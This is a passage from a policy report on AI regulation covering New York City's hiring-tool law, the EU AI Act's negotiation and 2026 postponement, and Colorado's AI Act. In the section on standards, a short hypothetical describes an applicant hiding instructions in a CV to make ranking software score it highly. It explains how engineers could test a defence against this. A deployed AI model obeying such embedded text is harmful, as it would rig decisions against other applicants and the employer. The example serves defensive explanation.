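DCWP's leadership and budget changed first. Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became DCWP's commissioner under the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) described a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division able to take on data-heavy investigations. The law firm advised companies to inventory their AI tools, including those used in hiring. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. The extra money and staff ease the lack of new resources, one of the obstacles Mayuga had described, but the agency has many other priorities, including hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions.

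The Council has added to Local Law 144 without amending it. Local Law 25 of 2026, New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*, orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees. In May, Council Member Julie Won introduced a bill to create an Office of Artificial Intelligence Oversight inside DCWP, with an online portal for complaints about AI in hiring, housing and credit. Hoodline (2026) reports that supporters presented the bill as a response to gaps in enforcing Local Law 144. The portal could avoid the problem of misrouted calls, but it would not fix the missing notices.

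The rules themselves appear unchanged. In August 2026 DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still said that enforcement "will begin" on 5 July 2023, and the newest events it listed were briefings from May 2023. It invited complaints but mentioned no new rule or programme of proactive checks. The rule proposals that WilmerHale listed in November concern hidden fees and AI chatbots, not the "substantially assist" test.

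DCWP's page didn't mention a fine either. The agency may have settled a case or sent warnings without making them public. But Levine uses social media to warn companies against practices he dislikes, so he would have little reason not to publicize the first penalty under Local Law 144.

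## The EU AI Act from proposal to law, 2021–2024

Unlike New York City's law, which covers one use of software, the EU AI Act covers most uses of AI in 27 countries. It took more than three years to go from announcement to enactment, and negotiators rewrote much of it during that time.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its proposal for the AI Act, COM(2021) 206, on 21 April 2021. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised European legislation on AI in her programme for 2019–2024. In its *Explanatory Memorandum*, the Commission said it wanted to protect people's safety and fundamental rights and to keep the EU a single market. Some member states were already considering their own AI laws, and the Commission feared a "patchwork" of national rules, a word American supporters of preemption also use about state laws.

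### The Commission's risk tiers

The duties it set out depended mainly on a system's purpose. The proposal's highest tier banned four practices: harmful subliminal manipulation, exploiting the vulnerabilities of children or disabled people, social scoring by public authorities, and, with exceptions, live face recognition by police in public places.

Companies could sell high-risk systems only if the systems met a list of requirements. A system was high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that already needed an outside safety check, such as a lift or medical device, or if its use was listed in Annex III, which covered eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit), policing, migration and the courts. The provider, meaning the company that makes the system, would have to manage the system's risks, use suitable training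 data, keep records, allow for human oversight and have the system assessed against these requirements before selling it. For most Annex III systems, the provider would do the assessment itself.

Chatbots and deepfakes were in a lighter tier that required only a notice that people were dealing with AI. All other AI, which is most of it, had no new duties. The final Act keeps these tiers but bans eight practices instead of four. A 2026 amendment added a ninth ban, on apps that generate sexual images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

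### How the EU agrees a law

The Commission proposes EU laws, which then go to the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the member states, and the elected European Parliament. The two have equal power, and a law passes only if both adopt the same wording. Each first settles its own position. Their negotiators then meet the Commission in closed sessions called trilogues to negotiate a common text. The member state that holds the Council's rotating presidency negotiates for the governments, whose ambassadors decide what concessions it may make. If the negotiators reach a deal, both institutions vote on it. A regulation such as the AI Act then binds people and companies in every member state directly, without national laws to implement it.

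The Council adopted its position unanimously on 6 December 2022. The European Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. Trilogues began the same day, and the fifth and last ran from 6 to 8 December. Parliament approved the resulting text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. The Council approved it in May, and Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 entered into force on 1 August.

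### Four provisions in four versions

The Council presidency set the three opening positions side by side in a restricted working paper for the last trilogue, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2023). The table adds the final Act and compares it with the 2021 proposal and Parliament's position.

| | Live face recognition by police | Listed systems that count as high-risk | Fundamental rights impact assessment | Maximum fines |
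|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Banned, except to find victims, prevent attacks or find suspects in 32 kinds of crime | All | None | €30m or 6% of turnover for the worst breaches; €20m or 4% for most others |
| Council, December 2022 | Banned, with wider exceptions | All but those "purely accessory" to a decision | None | Similar, with lower percentages for small firms |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Banned for everyone, without exceptions | Those that pose a significant risk; the provider must notify an authority if it thinks its system does not | Required of nearly all deployers of listed systems | €40m or 7% for banned practices; €20m or 4%, or €10m or 2%, for other high-risk breaches |
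| Final Act, 2024 | Banned, except to find certain victims and missing persons, prevent attacks or find suspects in 16 kinds of crime | All but those that meet an exemption, which the provider assesses itself | Required of public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | €35m or 7% for banned practices; €15m or 3% for most others |
| Final Act against 2021 | Strengthened | Both | Strengthened | Both |
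| Final Act against Parliament | Narrowed | Both | Narrowed | Both |

### Live face recognition

The Act's term "real-time remote biometric identification" covers the kind of scanning that London's police tried out. Under the Commission's text, a country had to pass a law before its police could do this, and a judge or independent authority had to approve each use, though in urgent cases approval could come afterwards. The 32 kinds of crime came from the European arrest warrant and included fraud, forgery and corruption, but a crime qualified only if its maximum sentence was at least three years.

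The Council added exceptions for attacks on critical infrastructure and any other crime with a maximum sentence of at least five years. Parliament deleted every exception and extended the ban from the police to everyone. It also wanted to allow searches of recorded footage only with a court's approval and only for serious crimes that had already happened.

Shortly before the last trilogue, the Spanish presidency warned the ambassadors that Parliament's demands went well beyond the governments' "very limited flexibilities". It proposed instead to offer Parliament bans on building face databases by scraping images from the internet and on emotion recognition at work and in schools, along with more safeguards on police use. The final deal followed this plan closely.

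Police in a country that allows live searches can still look for suspects, but only for 16 listed kinds of crime, such as murder, rape and terrorism, and only where the maximum sentence is at least four years. Suspected fraud no longer qualifies. Before using a system, police must assess its effect on fundamental rights and register it in a non-public section of the EU database. In an emergency they can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours and delete the results if it is refused. Police may now also search for any missing person, not just victims of crime.

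The rules are looser for searches of recorded footage. Police need approval from a judge or an authority within 48 hours, and may not run untargeted searches unconnected to a crime, a threat or a missing person, according to the Council of the EU presidency's summary of the deal, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). The police ban does not cover shops that scan customers' faces, though EU data protection law restricts the practice.

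### Which systems count as high-risk

The Commission's text classified every system on the Annex III list as high-risk. A program that only removed duplicate job applications might therefore have been subject to the same requirements as one that ranked the applicants. The Council and Parliament both wanted to exclude trivial cases but disagreed about who should identify them.

The Council's text exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision and so unlikely to cause significant risk, and required the Commission to define such cases within a year of the law entering into force. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's briefing *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022) called the text broadly more business-friendly, partly because of this exemption. Parliament's text would have required providers that considered their systems harmless to notify a national authority,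 which would have had three months to object. Providers that misclassified a system and sold it before that deadline would have faced a fine.

Negotiators settled on a different mechanism on 24 October 2023. It became Article 6(3), whose final wording is in the European Commission's *Article 6*. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. It must also meet at least one of these conditions:

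- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for instance by polishing the language of a draft.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. An example is software that flags a teacher's marks as out of line with that teacher's usual marking.
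- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating documents.

None of these exemptions applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal traits such as their performance at work. Scoring job applicants is profiling, so the weight an employer gives hiring software would almost certainly make no difference, unlike in New York.

The provider decides whether an exemption applies. It must write down its reasons before selling the system, register the system in an EU database and show its reasons to the authorities on request. The Act does not require advance approval of the decision, which Parliament had wanted. The Commission later proposed abolishing the registration duty for exempt systems, but Parliament and the Council kept it with simplified content, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Inspectors can at least start from a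 list of companies that have claimed an exemption, which New York's inspectors never had.

The negotiators also added uses to the Annex III list, including software that sets prices for life and health insurance, and emotion recognition and biometric categorisation systems that the Act does not ban. The Commission can change the exemptions, but it may add one only on "concrete and reliable evidence" that a listed system does no significant harm. No change may lower the overall level of protection.

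### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Parliament added the assessment, which neither the Commission nor the Council had proposed, and applied it to almost every deployer of a listed system, public or private. Under Parliament's text, a supermarket chain that bought software to rank job applicants, for example, would have had to identify the groups the software could harm, plan how to reduce that harm and give outside bodies, such as equality agencies and data protection authorities, six weeks to comment. If the chain could not produce a detailed plan, it could not have used the software.

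The Spanish presidency told the other governments in November 2023 that some form of assessment was "absolutely necessary" for a deal with Parliament, and proposed a version that would be "relatively light and easy to comply with". This version limited the duty to public bodies and private companies providing services of general interest, dropped the consultation, and let deployers skip anything they had already covered in a data protection assessment. The December deal extended the duty to lenders that score people's creditworthiness and insurers that price life and health cover.

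The supermarket chain would therefore not have to do a fundamental rights assessment under the final Act, though it would have other duties as a deployer, such as monitoring the software and telling its workers about it. A city council that bought the same software would have to do the assessment and send the results to the market surveillance authority. The EU requires these assessments mainly from public bodies, much as Canada's directive applies to its own government departments, whereas Wyden's bill in the US would have required assessments mainly from large companies.

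### Fines

The Commission proposed fines of up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever was higher, with lower tiers of €20 million or 4% and €10 million or 2% (Taylor Wessing, *AI Act*, 2022). The highest tier covered banned practices and high-risk systems built on unsuitable data. The final Act raised the maximum for banned practices to €35 million or 7% (Hannes Snellman, *CHAPTER XII*), but lowered it for most other breaches.

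For a company with €1 billion in yearly turnover, the maximum fines would be:

| Breach | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a banned practice | €60m | €70m | €70m |
| Unsuitable training data in a high-risk system | €60m | €40m | €30m |
| No human oversight in a high-risk system | €40m | €20m | €30m |

Parliament proposed the harshest penalties for banned practices but lighter ones than the Commission for many ordinary breaches. The lower fines probably matter more than the 7% maximum, because far more companies sell or use high-risk systems than banned ones.

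Small firms gained most from the changes to the fines. Their maximum fine is now the fixed amount or the percentage of turnover, whichever is lower, so a start-up with €2 million in turnover would face at most €140,000 for a banned practice. The Commission's proposal would have capped the same fine at €30 million, though authorities would have had to take the firm's size into account.

### General-purpose models and ChatGPT

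The 2021 proposal contained no duties for the makers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and go into many products. It classified systems as high-risk according to their intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The omission became obvious when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

The Council adopted its position six days later. The Czech presidency had already put a clause on general-purpose AI into earlier drafts, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*, so the Council's rules on the subject were not a response to ChatGPT. General-purpose systems that could serve high-risk purposes would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, and the Commission would have specified how within 18 months of the law entering into force. A provider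 could avoid this by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith and had no good reason to expect misuse.

Parliament voted in June 2023 with ChatGPT in mind. Its version of the law placed duties on the makers of foundation models, the large models on which such products run. The duties applied even before anyone had built a product on the model, and they covered companies that could have opted out under the Council's clause.

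By autumn the Spanish presidency was proposing stricter rules for the most powerful models and lighter ones for the rest. France, Germany and Italy then opposed binding rules on the models themselves. Euractiv, which had seen the three governments' joint paper, described its approach as "mandatory self-regulation" in a report reproduced on Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* page. Under their proposal, companies would follow a code of conduct and publish technical data sheets giving each model's intended uses and the results of bias studies. A European body would draw up guidelines, and companies would be penalised only for repeated breaches, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*. Table.Media's *AI Act* reported that other countries were somewhat more flexible.

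The governments argued that the law should regulate what people do with AI, as the 2021 proposal did. They probably also had their own industries in mind, since France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha were trying to compete with American companies. The weakness of the argument is that a firm building on someone else's model cannot inspect the model's training data or repeat its safety tests, so if only that firm has duties, it must vouch for things it cannot check.

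Euractiv reported on 10 November that the whole Act was at risk. The Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* The negotiators met again on 27 November but made no progress on the subject, Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported.

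The next day, the Council of the EU circulated a compromise draft that was close to the final result. It required all providers to document and evaluate their models, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models posing "systemic risk" had extra duties, and a company could show compliance by following a code of practice. The draft presumed that a model had the most advanced capabilities if its training had taken more than 10^26 floating-point operations (basic calculations). A model could also qualify by having at least 10,000 business users in the EU.

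The December deal set the threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Council's figure but higher than Parliament had initially wanted. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would be presumed to pose systemic risk under the Act, but under the November draft it would have counted only if it had enough business users or if the AI Office, a new body inside the Commission, had designated it. The deal was narrower on evaluation, which it required only for models with systemic risk. Their makers must also assess and reduce risks, protect the models against cyberattack and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation duties.

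France, Germany and Italy got codes of practice as the main way to comply, light duties for most models and a first year without fines. But they did not get their central demand, because the duties are law and the Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for a first breach.

### What companies and campaigners asked for

The three governments' paper is the best-documented attempt to change the text from outside the negotiating room. Just before the Council adopted its position in December 2022, BusinessEurope, the confederation of national employers' federations, praised the Council's decisions on the definition of AI and the classification of high-risk systems, but was "gravely troubled" that the Act as a whole would hold back the use of AI in Europe.

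The final Act kept much of what BusinessEurope had praised. Its definition of AI excludes simple software that follows rules written entirely by people, and Article 6(3) derives from the Council's filter. Companies lost on its overall direction, since it gained new duties for model makers and new bans the following year. BusinessEurope's statement shows what employers wanted, but it is not evidence that they caused the changes, because the Council had its own reasons to narrow a broad law.

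On the other side, EDRi (2021), a European network of digital rights groups, told the Commission in August 2021 that the Act should be based on fundamental rights, and pointed to its campaign to ban biometric mass surveillance. Parliament's position of June 2023 gave campaigners much of this, including a complete ban on live face recognition and a broad impact assessment. Trilogue negotiators dropped the complete ban and narrowed the assessment, but kept the bans on scraping faces and on emotion recognition at work and in schools, as well as the tighter list of crimes for police searches. Groups like EDRi did better with Parliament, and employers with the Council, so each side's gains in the final text partly reflect which institution won each point.

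### Did negotiation weaken the Act?

Critics can point out that under the 2021 proposal no company could take a listed system out of the high-risk tier, whereas a provider can now do so on its own assessment. The narrower definition of AI excludes some scoring formulas that the Commission's broad definition would probably have covered. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for national security, while the Commission's proposal exempted only military ones. Police and migration authorities register their high-risk systems where the public can't see them. The maximum fine for most breaches fell by a quarter, and the maximum for using unsuitable data fell by half. Several of these changes reduce what outsiders can check, and New York's experience suggests that this matters more than the number of duties.

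There is also a strong case that the Act grew. It has twice as many bans as the proposal, and its ban on social scoring extends to private companies, a change the Council of the EU had made in a 2021 compromise text. It adds duties for makers of general-purpose models and requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use most listed systems. The Commission had proposed to exempt the EU's existing large-scale migration and police databases unless they were significantly changed, but the final Act requires AI in them to comply by the end of 2030.

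The Act covers more practices and more companies than the Commission's 2021 proposal, so it is hard to say that it was weakened as a whole. It looks much weaker than Parliament's position, but that was a starting point for negotiations, and the governments had never accepted it. Article 6(3) is the change most likely to weaken the law. Its effect depends on how often providers claim an exemption they don't deserve and how often authorities examine those claims. There is little evidence on either point, because in 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties before they took effect.

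## The EU AI Act after adoption: dates, standards and the 2026 postponement

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties were set to apply in stages from February 2025 to August 2027. This gave companies time to prepare and governments time to appoint the authorities that would check them. The largest group of duties, those on high-risk systems, was due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them.

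### The timetable set in 2024

A law firm's summary, William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), quotes the Act's original timetable.

| Date | What was due to apply | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans; a duty on companies to ensure that staff understand AI | Applied on time |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on makers of general-purpose models; penalties; deadline for countries to appoint authorities | Duties applied, but most countries missed the deadline |
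| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest, including duties on high-risk systems listed in Annex III | High-risk duties postponed; most of the others applied |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties on high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as lifts | Postponed |

The Commission published guidelines on the bans in February 2025, the month the bans took effect. In August 2025 the makers of general-purpose models had to start documenting their models and publishing summaries of their training data, though the AI Office could not enforce these duties until August 2026.

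The European Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act began on schedule in August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Chatbots also had to tell users that they were dealing with a machine, and companies had to label deepfakes. More than 180 organisations had signed a voluntary code on marking AI-generated content. However, employers using software to rank job applicants had no new duties under the Act's high-risk rules.

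### How a standard turns a duty into a test

The Act describes most of its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms. For instance, a provider must manage risks and protect its system against attack, but the Act doesn't specify how much protection is enough. EU product law usually leaves such details to technical standards. For the AI Act, the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them.

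Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and an applicant hides text in a CV instructing the software to give the CV a high score. The company must protect its software against tampering, but its engineers can't tell from the law whether their defence is good enough. A standard could name this kind of attack, specify what a defence must achieve and list the evidence to keep. The engineers could run several hundred doctored CVs through the software, count how many succeeded and compare the result with the standard. An inspector could repeat the test later. CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, would provide criteria for judging whether a technical or organisational measure adequately addresses a vulnerability.

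Following a standard can also have a legal benefit. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews the finished standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if it reflects the law accurately. The standard then gives a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume a company that follows it meets the corresponding duties, unless there is evidence that it doesn't. Companies can show compliance in other ways, but they then have to convince the authority that their method is good enough.

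Some standards apply more to the company than to the product. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard for the Act in July 2026. It covers quality management, which means how a provider controls, documents and maintains its systems. An auditor can check whether the company has the required procedures and follows them, but a company could pass that check and still sell a tool that ranks women too low. The standard is therefore only useful alongside others on matters such as risk management.

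### Late standards and missing authorities

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and set a deadline of April 2025. That deadline passed, and a second request moved it to August 2026, the month companies would have had to comply. A timeline published by the Council of the EU projected delivery in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. Even if the standards had arrived on this schedule, companies would have had little or no time to apply them.

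In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC introduced an exceptional, temporary procedure to speed up standards. Normally a draft goes to national members and other interested parties for comment, in a stage called the Enquiry, and then to a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft with a positive Enquiry can skip the vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. The quality management standard was about to enter its Enquiry at the time and was published around nine months later. The draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and the cybersecurity standard reached the Enquiry only in May 2026. The cybersecurity standard is listed for publication in January 2027.

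The Commission also missed the Act's February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The guidelines were still being prepared in May, according to the Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026).

Most national governments missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for appointing at least two kinds of authority under the Act. Market surveillance authorities check systems already on sale and can impose fines. Notifying authorities approve the independent bodies that inspect certain high-risk systems before sale. Countries could organise these roles as they liked. According to the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, Cyprus gave every role to its communications commissioner, while Finland divided the work among existing regulators, including its energy and medicines agencies.

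*Portugal is not alone* (ECO News, 2025) reported that only seven of the 27 countries had named a supervisor a month after the deadline. Spain had created a new agency, while Germany, France and Italy were among those that had missed the deadline. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), written for the European Parliament's research service, reported that the Commission's list of national contact points had only eight entries by March 2026. Some countries may have chosen an authority without completing the formalities, so the list probably understates how many had chosen one.

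The missing national authorities may have been a bigger problem than the late standards, which got most of the public attention. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, points out that the Act could legally have applied without standards, because they are voluntary, but that it needs national enforcement bodies. Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own products, so without a market surveillance authority nobody would check those assessments. The lack of standards was the more immediate difficulty for companies, though, because they would have had to guess what an authority would later accept.

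### From the November 2025 proposal to the July 2026 law

In July 2025, 43 associations asked the European Commission not to "stop the clock" on the Act, according to Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*. On 19 November the Commission proposed a delay anyway, as part of a package of simplified digital rules.

Under the proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, duties on Annex III systems would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support tools were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. Duties on AI in regulated products would have applied twelve months after the confirmation, and no later than 2 August 2028. If the Commission had given its confirmation on 1 February 2027, an employer's hiring software would have had to comply from 1 August that year. Companies could not have known the dates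 in advance, and the Commission would in effect have controlled them. Parliament and the Council both preferred to make 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 the fixed dates.

According to the Parliament briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Commission estimated that its changes would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, including €222.75 million from dropping companies' duty to train their staff. The delay would save between €68 million and €204 million. The Commission did not do a separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments "technical in nature", although it acknowledged that complying with the Act could cost more than it had estimated in 2021.

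The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026, and the European Parliament adopted its own later that month by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Both accepted the delay, but negotiations broke down in late April. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* pointed out that the original date of 2 August would stand if the talks failed altogether. Companies would then have had to comply with duties that most governments were unprepared to enforce. Greens/EFA's *AI trilogue* (2026) blamed the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, for trying to exempt German industry. The Greens were a party to the dispute, but the final deal did take machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules.

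Negotiators reached that deal on 7 May, and Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The three groups furthest to the right accounted for 135 of the abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. According to Pisonero Hernández's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, the largest of the three, the Patriots for Europe, had tried to have the deal rejected, and all three said it did not simplify enough. The Greens and The Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act. Most of The Left voted against the deal, but 35 of the 46 Greens who took part voted for it.

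The Council approved *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* on 29 June 2026. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

### What the regulation changed

| Subject | AI Act, 2024 | After the 2026 regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III systems | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
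| AI in machinery | High-risk requirements apply directly | Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure it is sufficient | Companies must support it, with no guaranteed level |
| "Small mid-caps" (fewer than 750 staff) | Same maximum fines as large companies | Lower maximum fines for most breaches |
| Sensitive personal data to detect bias | Providers of high-risk systems may use it | Other providers and deployers may too, if strictly necessary |
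| Banned practices | Eight | Ten, from 2 December 2026 |

The delay is 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 for AI in products, but some systems will be exempt for longer. A system already on the market when the duties begin to apply is exempt until its provider changes its design significantly, and the exemption covers later copies of the same type and model. A hiring tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore still be sold to private employers in 2030 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The 2024 Act already exempted existing systems, but the postponement extends the exemption to systems released during the delay. Providers update software often, so many tools may lose the exemption quickly, depending on what authorities regard as a significant change.

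Machinery got the largest exception. Only a few of the Act's provisions now apply to AI in machinery, and the Commission must add AI requirements to the EU's separate machinery law. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the Act's rules on matters such as risk management, human oversight and incident reporting. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* objects that machinery law deals with physical safety, whereas AI in a machine can also set the pace of work and monitor the people using it. The objection has some merit, though software that evaluates workers should usually remain high-risk because Annex III covers employment. The regulation also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that only improves a product's convenience or efficiency no longer counts unless its failure would endanger people.

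Small mid-caps now have the same reduced cap on fines as small firms, except for banned practices. For a small mid-cap with €100 million in turnover, the maximum fine for breaching a high-risk duty falls from €15 million to €3 million, or 3% of turnover.

The new rule on sensitive data is harder to classify. Testing a hiring tool for racial bias requires some data on race, and New York's employers often had none. The regulation lets more companies use such data for testing, under safeguards that include deleting it afterwards. EDRi fears that this will make it normal to hold sensitive data in AI systems. But the rule could also help detect discrimination that nobody could otherwise measure.

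The regulation also added two bans to the Act. They cover AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Pisonero Hernández links the first ban to a scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. A provider breaches the bans if it sells a system for this purpose, or if its general image tool lacks reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant modification. Users breach the bans only if they use a system to make such material. An image generator with effective filters is therefore lawful, even if someone occasionally gets round them, as long as its provider corrects the misuse it learns about.

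The AI Office also became the only supervisor for most AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some areas, including policing and border control. The AI Office can carry out inspections and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Central supervision should make the largest providers easier to supervise, since enforcement against them no longer depends on each country having a working authority. The regulation requires the Commission to give the office enough permanent staff but does not set a number.

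The 2026 regulation weakened the high-risk rules by delaying them and narrowing their text, but it also added prohibitions and strengthened the regulator for the largest companies. The new prohibitions will do little to help people treated unfairly by hiring or credit software, because the EU postponed the rules for those systems.

### The case for delay and the objections

The Commission argued that companies could not reasonably comply without standards, guidance or functioning authorities, and that going ahead would have made compliance much more expensive without making people safer. Industry groups agreed with the Commission but differed on the timing. Telecoms companies wanted a full year after the standards were published, and SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted the dates to depend on standards. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, preferred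 fixed dates. Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, also considered the extension reasonable.

EDRi, Amnesty International and seven other organisations argued against the postponement in a joint paper, summarised in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*. They said that employers, schools and police forces already use the systems in question, so each month of delay leaves people without protection under these rules. They also feared a precedent in which companies that dislike a digital law could "treat implementation as a second chance" to weaken it. They criticised the Commission for reopening the Act instead of concentrating on guidance, resources and standards.

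Part of this criticism also applies to national governments. They were late in appointing authorities, then voted in the Council for a postponement justified partly by the lack of those authorities. A government that doesn't want to enforce a rule could learn that doing nothing can help to delay it. There is no evidence that any government was late on purpose, and ordinary slowness is the likelier explanation, since more than two-thirds of the countries were missing from the list in March 2026.

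The EU could have let the duties apply in August 2026 but delayed fines for a year, as it had done for makers of general-purpose models. Companies would then have had a legal reason to start preparing, and rejected job applicants could at least have pointed to a duty in force. But companies might have had to redo much of that work once the standards came out, and small providers would have been least able to afford it. Whether delaying only the fines would have been better depends on how many companies would have prepared properly without standards, which the Commission's cost estimates don't cover.

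The final law kept registration for exempt systems, which the Commission had planned to end. EU data protection authorities, the European consumer organisation BEUC and doctors' representatives had all opposed the change. But the entries are simplified, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether an exemption is justified.

The new dates leave little time to spare. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to explain how the Act fits with product safety law, and until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring systems after sale, three months before the Annex III duties apply. Under the regulation, the Commission is to have the support measures ready in time to avoid further delays. If they are late again, legislators could amend the date a second time.

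### Enforcement of the bans since February 2025

The bans have applied longer than almost any other part of the Act, so they should offer the best evidence about national enforcement. No national authority appears to have announced a case, a decision or a fine over a banned practice by early December 2026.

For most of that time the authorities may not have had the power to act. The Commission reported in May 2026 that the rules for enforcing the bans would apply only from 2 August 2026, and member states told it that enforcement mechanisms were "not yet operational". But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* dates enforcement from 2 August 2025. The two accounts probably refer to different parts of the law. The chapter on penalties applied from August 2025, while the chapter on market surveillance, which covers inspections, applied from the Act's general application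 date a year later. Neither chapter could be enforced in a country until it had a national authority.

The absence of cases is therefore weak evidence that companies obeyed the bans in the first eighteen months. The Commission did open a formal investigation into generative AI under other EU laws in January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Data protection authorities could also have acted under their own law where a banned practice involved personal data.

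Since August 2026, national authorities have shared enforcement with the AI Office and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which covers the EU's own institutions. The AI Office has opened a public complaint tool and a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers. The confidential channel may matter more, because insiders can know about a banned practice that the people it affects never see. New York's complaint system did not overcome this difficulty. Four months is a short time to complete an investigation, and the two newest bans had applied for only three days by 5 December. The Commission said in August that effective enforcement would still depend on member states appointing their authorities properly and giving them enough resources.

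## Colorado's AI Act, repealed before it applied

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the first broad AI law in any American state, and like the EU's it put its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Those duties were due to apply on 30 June 2026, about five weeks before the EU's. The EU postponed its duties a few days before they were due, while Colorado repealed its act before any company had to comply with it. The replacement still gives people notices and appeals when software turns them down, but it no longer requires companies to look for discrimination.

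### What the 2024 law required

Senate Bill 24-205 passed the Colorado House by 41 votes to 22 on 8 May 2024, and Governor Jared Polis signed it nine days later. The bill classified an AI system as high-risk if it made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, a consequential decision about someone, such as whether to hire them, lend to them or rent them a home.

The Act mainly required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in how a system treated or affected people based on race, sex, age or other protected characteristics. If the attorney general sued, the law presumed that a company had taken reasonable care when it had met certain requirements, which the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises. A deployer needed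 a risk management programme, a yearly impact assessment and a yearly check that the system was not discriminating. It also had to notify people and let them correct their data and appeal. A developer had to give its customers the information they needed for their impact assessments. Both had to tell the attorney general about discrimination within 90 days of discovering it.

The presumption gave companies a fairly clear but expensive way to protect themselves. A company also had a defence if it followed a recognised risk management framework and found and corrected its own violations.

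### Two years of attempts to change it

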